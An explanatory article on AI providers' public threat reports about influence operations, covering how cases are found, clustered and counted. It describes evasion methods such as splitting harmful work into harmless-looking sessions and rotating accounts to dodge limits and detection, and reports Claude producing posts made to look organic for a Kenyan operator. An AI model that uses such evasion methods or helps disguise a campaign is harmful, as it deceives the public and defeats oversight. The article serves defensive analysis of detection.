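# AI developers' public reports on disrupting coordinated influence and abuse operations

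## What the reports are and how to read one

A company that runs an AI model for the public (a provider) can see how customers use the model and can close their accounts. Since February 2024, several providers have published threat reports, which describe misuse that their own investigators found and stopped, usually through case studies. The misuse includes covert political campaigns, scams, surveillance of dissidents, hacking, and the bulk copying of one company's model by another. Outsiders rarely see the conversations behind a case, so anyone using the reports as evidence needs to know what goes into them.

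Many of the cases are influence operations, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish the most reports, define that term slightly differently, so their tallies are not exactly comparable. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it covers deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or their aims. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), concealment is typical of an influence operation but not required. Anthropic's definition can therefore cover a case in which people used its model, Claude, to produce copy for the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti, which publish under their own names.

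A standard method in these campaigns is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while pretending to be independent or to be someone else. In Anthropic's example, an actor creates a hundred fake profiles of ordinary citizens and has them all push one political view over a week.

### Who publishes, and since when

OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of the reports. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers and state-backed campaigns, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. Microsoft published a post on the subject in the month OpenAI's series began, and OpenAI has since used categories from that post to sort hackers' requests. Meta follows an older practice, in which social media companies announce the fake networks they remove from their own sites. Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence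 team, was previously Meta's global lead of threat intelligence, according to the speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

The main reports, by date:

- February 2024: OpenAI begins its public threat reporting with a post on state-affiliated groups; Microsoft's post is dated 14 February.
- Late May 2024: OpenAI's first report on influence operations covers five campaigns, as described in SC Magazine's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*.
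- 9 October 2024: OpenAI follows up, in a year of many elections, with OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).
- February 2025: OpenAI covers, among others, actors who appear to come from China and Iran, the subject of Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways*.
- March 2025: Anthropic's first report has one influence case, a commercial network.
- June 2025: OpenAI covers ten operations from three months, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).
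- August 2025: Anthropic publishes its next report.
- 7 October 2025: OpenAI puts its running total at over 40 networks in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).
- November 2025: Anthropic describes a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous hacking.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses three AI labs of copying its model through about 24,000 accounts, a figure from International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.
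- 25 February 2026: OpenAI issues another collection of cases, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).
- 10 June 2026: OpenAI describes two clusters of accounts from China in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).
- 25 August 2026: OpenAI devotes a report to one Russian campaign built around a supposed think tank.
- September 2026: Anthropic covers seven kinds of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.
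- 30 September 2026: OpenAI reports an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.
- 8 October 2026: OpenAI covers one Russian and one Iranian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.
- 16 November 2026: Google publishes the latest post in its own series, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).
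- 20 November 2026: OpenAI explains how it acts each week against accounts that copy its models, as told in OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

Through February 2026, most of OpenAI's reports were collections from several months of work. Since June 2026, it has tended to publish one or two cases at a time, in quick succession. Anthropic's latest report, by contrast, covers eight months in one document. The number of reports per year is therefore a poor measure of the amount of abuse, or even of the amount of investigating.

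### The parts of a case study

A full case study has five parts: who ran the operation, what they did with the model, how far the result spread, what traces they left, and what the provider did about it. OpenAI's June 2026 report contains two cases, "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". The second is a convenient example because it is short and has the usual OpenAI headings (Actor, Behavior, Platform operations, Impact).

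Under "Actor", OpenAI first states the action: it banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. A cluster is the set of accounts on one provider's service that investigators judge to belong to a single operation. The section then gives the attribution, which is the judgement of who ran the operation and on whose behalf, with a stated degree of confidence. The evidence here is mostly language. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and used terms common in China's public security system, and they connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that they were likely supporting the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but said it could not establish which institution they worked for. These hedges are part of the finding, and shortening "likely originated in China" to "the Chinese government" turns a claim about where the users were into a claim about who they worked for.

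"Behavior" covers the requests to ChatGPT for short English comments, political cartoons, edits to work reports, and a design for a system to monitor social media. "Platform operations" covers activity outside ChatGPT, by the accounts on X that posted the material and other accounts that interacted with them.

Under "Impact," OpenAI gives a rating on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI chose Category One, the lowest, which is for activity on one platform with no sign of breakout, and noted that most of the posts it found drew little or no visible engagement. "Data Center Bandwagon" has no impact heading of its own, and OpenAI wrote that the operation's comments went out on multiple platforms, which does not fit the definition of Category One. The only statement about that case's impact is a general one in the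 introduction, that OpenAI found no meaningful breakout. Recording both cases as "Category One" in a database is therefore probably an error.

The least detailed part of the June report is its indicators, the published traces, such as domains or social media handles, by which others can recognise an operation. The report has screenshots and a few hashtags but no separate list, so an outside researcher has little to search for. Anthropic's September 2026 cases often end with a list of indicators, including domains, hosting addresses and fake accounts.

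OpenAI's description of the June case also omits the number of accounts, the date of the ban, and the lead (the first signal that made an investigator look), all of which would help someone assess a detector. Anthropic often gives the lead in a closing passage called "Disruption and mitigations". For example, the lead on a Russian operation in the Central African Republic was a tip from the outside research project All Eyes on Wagner.

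Headings vary from report to report. In its October 2025 hacking cases, OpenAI put the text or code the model produced under "Completions" and the bans under "Impact". In August 2026 it separated "AI activity" from "Non-AI activity". Anthropic gives each case a code beginning with GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and lists key findings before describing how the actors worked. It is easier to look for the five parts under whatever headings they appear, and to note which are missing.

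Confusing an operation with a cluster misleads readers more than the changing headings do. An operation is everything one actor does, on the provider's service and elsewhere, while a cluster is only the part on the service. The size of the cluster can greatly overstate or understate the size of the operation. Anthropic's September report describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. It also describes a French advertising agency with one Claude account, about 70 fake news sites, a matching set of X accounts, and more than 250 other X accounts for commenting. Judged by the number of banned accounts, the first operation looks 29 times as large as the second.

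### What a provider can see

A social media company usually discovers an influence operation when its posts are already in circulation. Anthropic points out that an AI provider may discover one earlier, because people use the model to choose targets, plan the campaign and write the material. The provider also sees the instructions behind a text. In the Russian campaign of August 2026, OpenAI found that the operators had told ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Readers on Substack saw only the resulting English text.

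Operators' office paperwork is the more surprising source, and it can reveal parts of an operation in which the model played no role. KIOS reported that one Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write a performance review that described how its staff had built and run the campaign, and that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review. Anthropic found employment contracts and scoring sheets for staff. In October 2026 the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. In KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, put this down to underlings looking for a shortcut.

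A developer's view of how its AI is used can also connect activity that looks unrelated from outside. In early 2025 OpenAI found that one actor was behind both a set of comments attacking a Chinese dissident and a series of Spanish-language articles in Latin American newspapers. According to Fox News, Nimmo told reporters that his team could not have connected the two without seeing the AI use.

Developers cannot directly see what happens to text after it leaves their systems. Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation is live, and that it then relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. OpenAI could see a letter to a US senator that a China-linked operation ran through ChatGPT in 2025, but could not confirm that anyone had sent it.

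Operators' internal documents need particular care, because the people who write them have a reason to impress their bosses. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that some of the Russian operators of October 2026 asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, though they had played no part in them. A document in a provider's logs is strong evidence that somebody wrote it, but much weaker evidence that the events it describes happened.

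A provider also doesn't see work done with other tools. The Russian think tank's website carried articles that did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Other operators split their work among several companies' models, so each company sees only part of it. Some use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so no provider has logs to search.

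Even in the logs, a request may look harmless. Translating text, fixing code and setting up websites are ordinary tasks that also make up most of the work in a scam or propaganda campaign. OpenAI calls this the gray zone and says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into it. It looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. This is a large part of why the investigations cover groups of accounts and their habits over time.

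Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page breaks the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, share. Publication is part of the last step, and Anthropic shares findings only "when relevant". A case can end at any earlier step without being published.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a provider catches abusive operations. Precision is the share of flagged operations that were abusive, and recall is the share of all abusive operations that the provider caught.

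Suppose that 100 operations use a model in a given year. The provider flags 40 suspected operations, and 36 of these are real; the other 4 are innocent customers who happened to look suspicious. Then

precision = 36 / 40 = 90%

recall = 36 / 100 = 36%

The provider is right nine times out of ten when it flags an operation, but it still misses 64 operations. A threat report can include only the 36 that the provider caught, because it does not know about the rest.

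If the true number was instead 400, the same 40 flags and 36 real cases would give the same precision, but recall would fall to 9%. The published reports would be identical either way. Well-documented cases, however many, are evidence that the provider's investigators can recognise an operation once they are looking at it, but they don't show how often the investigators fail to look.

The reports also give an incomplete picture of precision. If a provider clears the 4 innocent customers during its investigation, it has no case to publish, and if it bans them by mistake, it may never find out. The published cases may also be only some of the 36. Anthropic says it chose its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse.

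Both measures also depend on whether the unit is an operation or an account. If the provider had found only 3 of the 29 accounts run by the man in Bangladesh, it would have caught one operation out of one but only about 10% of the accounts, and he could have carried on with the other 26. A claim about recall can't be interpreted without knowing which unit it uses.

Time to detection is how long an operation used the model before the provider banned it. The provider can, however, work this out for the cases it caught, at least from the first activity it can trace. Anthropic has said that it often banned accounts engaged in copying its models within two hours of a campaign's start, according to International Business Times UK. That figure, too, covers only campaigns that Anthropic noticed.

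The large totals in the reports have the same limit. OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks by October 2025, and by November 2026 it was acting each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in copying campaigns. Both numbers count only what OpenAI detected. Calculating recall, the share of all operations that were detected, would also require a count of undetected operations, which OpenAI doesn't have.

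## Finding the first suspicious account

An investigation starts with a lead. Anthropic names four sources of leads: its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners (which can be research groups or rival AI companies), and publicly available information. Investigators also search for actors they already know. Each method is better at finding some kinds of operation than others, so the mix of methods affects which operations appear in the reports.

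### How Anthropic found its nine influence cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic usually explains in one sentence how it found each influence operation. The last column of this table gives as much of the lead as that sentence reveals.

| Operation | Anthropic's account of the discovery | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia (GTG-84005) | "internal detections" | Internal signal of unknown type |
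| Russian state-media writers (GTG-24015) | "internal detections" | Internal signal of unknown type |
| French agency's fake news sites on six continents (GTG-54002) | "ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region" | Not stated |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions (GTG-34001) | "internal investigations" | Not stated |
| Fake news in rural Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | "internal investigations" | Not stated |
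| Exiled Iranian opposition movement (GTG-84006) | "internal investigations" | Not stated |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the UAE (GTG-84002) | "internal investigations" | Not stated |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (GTG-04001) | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Outside researchers |
| Political posts in Kenya (GTG-54004) | Tip from OpenAI | Another provider |

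Only the last two rows identify a lead. "Internal detections" could mean that software flagged a prompt, that several accounts shared a payment card, or that an account matched a pattern from an earlier case.

"Internal investigations" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify what prompted them. Anthropic says the tip from All Eyes on Wagner helped it start an "internal review", and that after OpenAI's tip it "conducted an internal investigation". Had Anthropic left out the tips, both cases would read like the one in Bangladesh. Some of the five investigation cases may therefore have begun with a newspaper article or a tip from a partner who wanted no credit. The report doesn't establish that Anthropic found seven of the nine operations itself. Even if Anthropic did, seven of nine would not be a recall figure, because the nine exclude every operation that nobody found.

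In the French case, Anthropic also mentions investigations "in the region", but which region is unclear because the network covered six continents. It may be central Africa, since the sites covered the Democratic Republic of Congo especially closely. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. That could be the day Anthropic noticed the coordination or only the day the articles appeared. The report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onward, so if Anthropic did notice that day, the account probably stayed open for at least another eleven weeks.

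### Automated flags

Most automated detection relies on classifiers, programs trained to score a prompt or a response for signs of a particular kind of misuse. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the exchange, send the account to a human reviewer, or both. Classifiers can check far more text than people can, and they can flag users the provider didn't already know about.

One blocked request can lead investigators to a larger operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, although the classifier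 had already blocked every related exchange. Investigators found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

The main weakness of classifiers is that the thing they look for is so rare. In late September 2026 Anthropic analysed a random sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), about 0.002% broke its election rules, which is roughly five conversations. Suppose a classifier caught every violation and wrongly flagged only one innocent conversation in a thousand. In a million conversations it would flag 20 real violations and about 1,000 innocent exchanges, so

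precision = 20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

About 49 of every 50 flags would be false alarms, and some of the real violations would come from individuals who aren't part of an operation. The provider can raise the threshold and miss more violations, pay people to review the flags, or wait for a second signal from the same account.

A classifier also detects only what its designers built it to detect. Anthropic built its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. The classifier largely didn't impede two state-supported projects on venoms and toxins that could have yielded either medicines or poisons, and Anthropic says this was by design.

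Other operations contain no single exchange worth flagging. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its standing instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the scheme for making money. Anthropic doesn't say how it found the studio, but it says that general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like these, which come through networks that resell access to Claude. Such checks can use how an account was created and how it connects, regardless of what its users write.

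An actor can also split a harmful job into harmless pieces. One Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over small sessions. Influence operations can use the same method. Two outside organisations, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the McCain Institute, tested Claude's defences before the 2026 US midterm elections. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic abrieron sus primeras salas de crisis* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude refused isolated harmful requests but could miss a campaign divided among many innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic then added classifiers for such cases.

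Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to detection. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of simulated influence operations and Claude Opus 4.7 in 94%. The simulations ran over several turns and followed real operators' tactics, but they measured the model's behavior, and a refusal doesn't help detection unless someone then looks at the account. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused several requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. Anthropic credits "internal detections" for the case but doesn't say whether those refusals were among them.

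### Grouping conversations with Clio

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations. As *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on extracting private information from its output, describe it, the system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes short descriptions of it, such as its topic. The model has instructions to leave out personal details.
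2. A second model turns one of these descriptions into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups.
3. A third model reads samples from each group and gives the group a title and a summary. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad ones such as "writing assistance" to narrow ones that an analyst can examine.
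4. A fourth model rates each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

K-means works by choosing k centres and assigning each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for conversation i, and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of that conversation's group. The algorithm doesn't need a description of abuse, so it can find kinds of misuse that no classifier exists for.

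Clio's best-known find was a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the accounts were banned because asking for blog keywords, which is normally fine, becomes a problem when many accounts do it abusively for free.

Clio groups conversations by similarity, but similar conversations aren't necessarily coordinated. A thousand students with the same homework could produce as tight a group as a thousand fake accounts. To tell the two apart, or to ban anyone, investigators have to trace the group back to its accounts and check when they were created, how they connect, and what else they do.

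The privacy rules can also hide small operations. Clio discards groups with few users or few conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. A spam network with hundreds of accounts would easily pass that filter. But the French agency in the table had one Claude account, so if its requests formed their own group, a minimum number of users could hide them.

It is unclear how much Clio still contributes to finding operations. Anthropic's undated help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes it as in use, but none of the nine discovery statements in the table mentions it. Anthropic also added classifiers for campaigns split into many small tasks. These address the same problem and are the nearest thing to an extension of Clio, but Infobae doesn't say whether they build on it.

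### The election rooms of autumn 2026

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Anthropic used Clio to track how often people discussed the vote with Claude. For the midterms of 3 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set up rooms with dedicated staff, their first for a US election. Meta had done the same in 2018.

OpenAI opened its Election Operations Center on 29 October. Myers (2026), in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*, describes more than a dozen people working around the clock in a small conference room in San Francisco, with a second centre in Washington. OpenAI officials told Myers that scores of people were involved, while Infobae, citing Politico, reports hundreds. The counts may differ in whether they include people who helped the centre but weren't assigned to it.

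The centre's staff examined prompts that OpenAI's systems had automatically flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election. Myers gives the example of a request to design a campaign about ballot stuffing and spread it through fake accounts. When OpenAI found material intended for a social media platform, it notified that platform. The centre also handled reports of unexpected model behaviour and suspected rule-breaking. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) said the centre would stay open until officials had counted all the votes.

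Anthropic placed its analysts in San Francisco, New York and Washington. A spokesperson said the analysts were monitoring the platform for misuse, but the company did not say how many there were. Myers's description of staff working through flagged prompts applies only to OpenAI.

A room like this mainly shortens the time between a flag and a decision. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Meta, said that companies create such rooms for problems they can't foresee and need an established process for sorting those problems quickly. But people who work from flagged prompts still depend on the system that flags them. A system designed to detect false claims about voting could easily miss an operation like "Data Center Bandwagon", the Chinese campaign about AI infrastructure that OpenAI described in June.

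When Myers wrote, OpenAI had not disclosed any specific attempt to interfere in the midterms. Anthropic had reported one, in which the foreign operators of a fake news site used Claude to write midterm coverage that favoured Russian, Iranian and North Korean narratives. Anthropic blocked them, but Infobae doesn't say how it found them.

### Tips from another provider: the Kenya case

A tip comes from someone who has already judged the activity suspicious, so it is usually more precise than an automated flag. Its value depends on what the source saw and is willing to share.

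In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, meaning that an actor had returned after an earlier ban. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Kenya and found one Claude account that a single person was using to mass-produce political posts. The sequence implies that this was the actor OpenAI had seen, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI passed on a name, a hashtag or a technical trace, so an outsider can't tell how much searching Anthropic still had to do.

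The actor chose the topic, talking points and hashtags. Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts for X and counted the characters in each. Its instructions were to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. In several sessions, Claude delivered the batch as a small interactive page with a button to copy all the posts.

Many of the posts praised Opiyo Wandayi, Kenya's energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices, and carried the hashtags #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 general election, and attacked the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta.

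The same person used the same template, word for word, to advertise Kenyan shops and brands under the marketing names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer". In one job, the person turned a promotional message into posts that appeared independent, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic says this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to push a message. It did not identify the person or the client. It judged the political work plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement. It placed the operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

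The retail work makes this case hard to detect automatically. A classifier trained on political manipulation might flag the posts about electricity prices but would have no basis for flagging the adverts. A rule that looked for 50 short posts written to sound organic would catch both, along with many ordinary marketers. OpenAI's tip supplied the missing fact that someone had already been caught and come back.

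Anthropic also passes information to other companies. The dating-app studio used other firms' models to suggest replies, score faces and make profile pictures, and Anthropic sent the details to those firms. Such exchanges help most with actors who use several services or move from one to another after a ban. They don't help with an operation that every provider has missed or one that runs entirely on open-weight models.

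### Outside researchers and public reporting

Outside researchers can recognise people and institutions that a provider would not. In the Central African Republic case, most of the text looked like the work of a regular local journalist, which made it very hard for a classifier to detect. Anthropic got the lead from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner and had already studied the radio station that carried the material. All Eyes on Wagner also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

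Researchers usually need something visible to start from, such as a broadcast or a website, so they would struggle to find an operation that is still being planned. They also cover only the countries and groups they know, and few places have an organisation as specialised as All Eyes on Wagner.

Public reporting has the same limits, and the provider also has to find the article and work out from it what to search for. An article may name a company or a website, but it won't contain the company's Claude account number. The match may also come years after the article is published. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a leaked brochure to describe a surveillance product from S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was being used, by S2T or on its behalf, to build a closely similar system. Anthropic says its findings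 corroborated the article, which leaves open whether the article led investigators to the account or only helped them understand it afterwards.

### Starting from known actors

Google has an unusual advantage here because it tracks hackers across the internet as well as on its own AI service. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that its findings drew on Gemini, its own research, and the work of Mandiant, the Google unit that helps organisations after a break-in. Many of the findings concern groups that Google had already labelled, using "APT" (advanced persistent threat) for established groups and "UNC" for sets of activity it has not yet fully classified.

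Google doesn't describe the search step by step, but it probably relies on traces such as malware and server addresses, which Mandiant's staff collect after a break-in. If a Gemini account later connects from one of those servers, investigators can read its requests knowing who probably sent them.

That knowledge matters most when the requests look ordinary. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a "fleet management" application. If an unknown user had asked for the same help, the application could have passed for logistics software. Google judged that it probably managed a network of relays for hiding the origin of internet traffic. One clue was that it sent traffic through up to three relays, while an ordinary VPN typically uses one.

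In other cases, behaviour alone might have been enough to flag an account. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. A check on prompt volume could have caught this without any information about who was behind it. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and help find flaws in router firmware. Many legitimate researchers make similar requests, so this one is alarming largely because of the group's history.

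Anthropic has tried a broader version of the same approach, searching 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. A list of suspect institutions narrows the search, but someone still has to judge what each user is doing.

Known actors are worth watching, partly because they return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) concerns new accounts from a Russian operation that OpenAI had first described a year earlier. But watching known actors finds more of what investigators already know. Suppose actors on a watch list run 50 of 100 operations, and investigators find 30 of those 50 but only 5 of the rest. Known actors then account for 30 of the 35 published cases, or 86%, although they run only half of the operations.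 If the company updates its watch list from its own cases, next year's search will start with the same bias.

Automated detection can drift the same way when a company trains it on past cases. Anthropic says it built new detections around the operation's behaviour in five of its nine influence cases. That should help against the same operator or a close imitator, but it does much less against someone who works differently. Clio-style grouping and tips from outsiders are useful partly because they can reveal operations that don't resemble past cases.

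The effect also limits what readers can conclude from a gap in the cases. The nine influence operations Anthropic reported came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none came from the Americas. There may have been few operations there to find, or Anthropic's leads may have pointed to other regions.

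## Linking accounts into one cluster

A lead usually points to one account, but the person behind that account may have others. Investigators look for accounts that share its traits, such as a payment card, an internet address or an unusual prompt. Each match links two accounts, and connected accounts form a cluster. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a prompt with C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have nothing in common.

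One bad link can therefore cause many accounts to be wrongly attributed to the same actor. If two unrelated actors have 50 accounts each, and investigators have grouped both sets correctly, a single mistaken match between the sets merges them into a cluster of 100 accounts. Only 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs of accounts in that cluster share an owner, so about half the pairs are wrong.

Merging unrelated actors like this exaggerates the size of an operation and can lead a provider to ban innocent customers. The opposite error is splitting, in which investigators treat one actor's accounts as several operations or find only some of them. Splitting inflates the number of operations and leaves any missed accounts open. Requiring stronger evidence for each link reduces merging but makes splitting more likely.

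### Influence clusters with only one account

In five of the nine influence cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, the entire cluster on Claude was a single account.

| Operation | Claude accounts | Network outside Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | 1 | A radio station, Telegram channels, local news outlets |
| LKM Company (the French agency) | 1 | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts |
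| Malaysia | 1 | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site |
| Kenya | 1 | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, number not given |
| Campaign directed from the UAE | 1 | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation |
| Russian state-media writers | 4, each with a different user | State outlets and Telegram channels |
| Iranian institutions | 3, one per institution | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms |
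| Bangladesh | 29, all run by one person | Channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Not given; at least four people | Television, radio and social media |

The number of accounts in the UAE case is slightly uncertain, because Anthropic first describes one account and later says it banned "the accounts". Anthropic refers to the Russian case as four operations and the Iranian case as three. Counted that way, the nine cases contain 14 operations, 12 of which had one Claude account each. Only the Bangladesh and Iranian opposition operations had a group of Claude accounts that a detector of group behaviour could have found.

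A campaign needs many accounts on X because each one has to pass for a separate person, but a single Claude account can write for all of them. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake profiles, but to Anthropic it would have looked like one customer building software.

The table also shows that a case number doesn't always identify a cluster. Anthropic filed the four Russian accounts under one code, GTG-24015, because all four users supplied Russian state media, but it describes no technical link between them. A dataset that lists the accounts as coordinated may therefore group people who never worked together.

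### Shared infrastructure and timing: LKM Company

Anthropic had only one Claude account to start from, so it had to trace the LKM network outwards. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the network than for others.

The evidence of a link is strongest for the fake news sites. Someone registered their domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all behind a single deployment, apparently one software installation that served every site. Anthropic lists the deployment's identifier among its indicators and says that it ties the network to the one account. This is much better evidence than a shared server address, because cheap hosting companies put many unrelated websites on the same server, and an outsider can't easily add a site to somebody else's deployment.

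A shared deployment can still mislead when a web agency runs sites for several clients, because it identifies the agency but the clients may have nothing to do with one another. LKM is itself an agency, and Anthropic found that its network changed political sides depending on who was paying. The 70 sites are therefore one cluster because one company ran them, though several customers may have ordered the articles.

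The link to the commenting accounts is weaker. Most of them dated from June and July 2025, many had AI-generated profile photos, and they amplified the network's material in coordinated groups. But a seller of ready-made accounts could produce a batch with similar photos and creation dates and rent it to several clients, so the count of 70 sites is probably more reliable than the count of 250 commenters. Anthropic also noticed an X account that presented itself as a Congolese civilian "digital army" and followed several accounts in the network. An account can follow others without being connected to them, and Anthropic didn't say that this one belonged to LKM.

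The near-identical articles that appeared within three minutes of each other are also evidence, but the timing alone would prove little. If two unrelated sites each publish 20 articles a day at random times, the expected number of pairs that fall within three minutes of each other is

20 × 20 × 6 / 1,440 ≈ 1.7 per day

where 6 is the width of the window in minutes and 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Busy sites will coincide almost every day. Similar wording makes coincidence much less likely, but two newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency may also publish the same text within minutes. The LKM articles had a further oddity, which was that the operators had adjusted the tone of each one for a different regional audience. Ordinary agency copy doesn't vary like that.

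The network behind these sites worked in about 20 languages and sometimes rewrote the same story to suit opposing ideologies. Grouping the sites by political viewpoint would therefore have wrongly split them into opposing groups.

People in the target countries also saw only a fraction of the network. In Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026), Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker at Soma Média Lab in Kinshasa, said that his team had not recognised the operation's full extent. Of the at least 8,913 articles the network published, 318 (less than 4%) were about the Democratic Republic of Congo. A Congolese team that found all 318 would still have had little reason to look for sister sites aimed at Brazil or the United States.

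### Reused prompts and output formats: Bangladesh

In the Bangladeshi operation, by contrast, one operator in Gaibandha District switched between the 29 accounts to get around usage limits and detection. A program called "fake_news_3.py" sent the requests in batches, each for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator.

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. These minimums match the output of 100 batches. If the batches were spread evenly over the 29 accounts, each account would have produced only three or four. No account would have stood out by volume, and an investigator who found only one might have taken its owner for a minor nuisance.

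The format is much more distinctive. Many people ask for headlines, but very few unrelated users would ask for the same 15, 3 and 15 items about Bangladeshi politics in Bengali. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the 29 accounts, but it lists the scripts and the output format as indicators, so the format probably played a part.

Reused prompts are good evidence that accounts are linked only when the prompts are rare outside the operation. LKM's prompts specified output in JSON, a standard data format, along with formatted HTML, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Each of these requirements is routine in automated publishing, and although the combination is less common, a popular website-building plug-in could still send it for thousands of customers.

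Matching prompts can wrongly link accounts whose operators use similar hacking tools. PentAGI is a public framework that automates attacks with AI agents, and anyone who downloads it gets much of the same supporting software. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking criminal and a French-speaking hacktivist using frameworks of this kind, and reported no connection between the two. Matching their prompts would mainly have shown that they had chosen similar software.

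Office routines can also make unrelated users look alike. In one Chinese surveillance case, a local state security bureau told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. In another, a likely government contractor told it to act as a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" for the Chinese government. Both used templates to produce regular briefings about dissidents. Anthropic kept the cases separate, as GTG-14021 and GTG-14022. Similar instructions are a weak reason to merge them when many Chinese offices produce such briefings. The security bureau had also put its method, including the prompt, in a manual, so the same wording could later appear in the accounts of colleagues who had no part in the original work.

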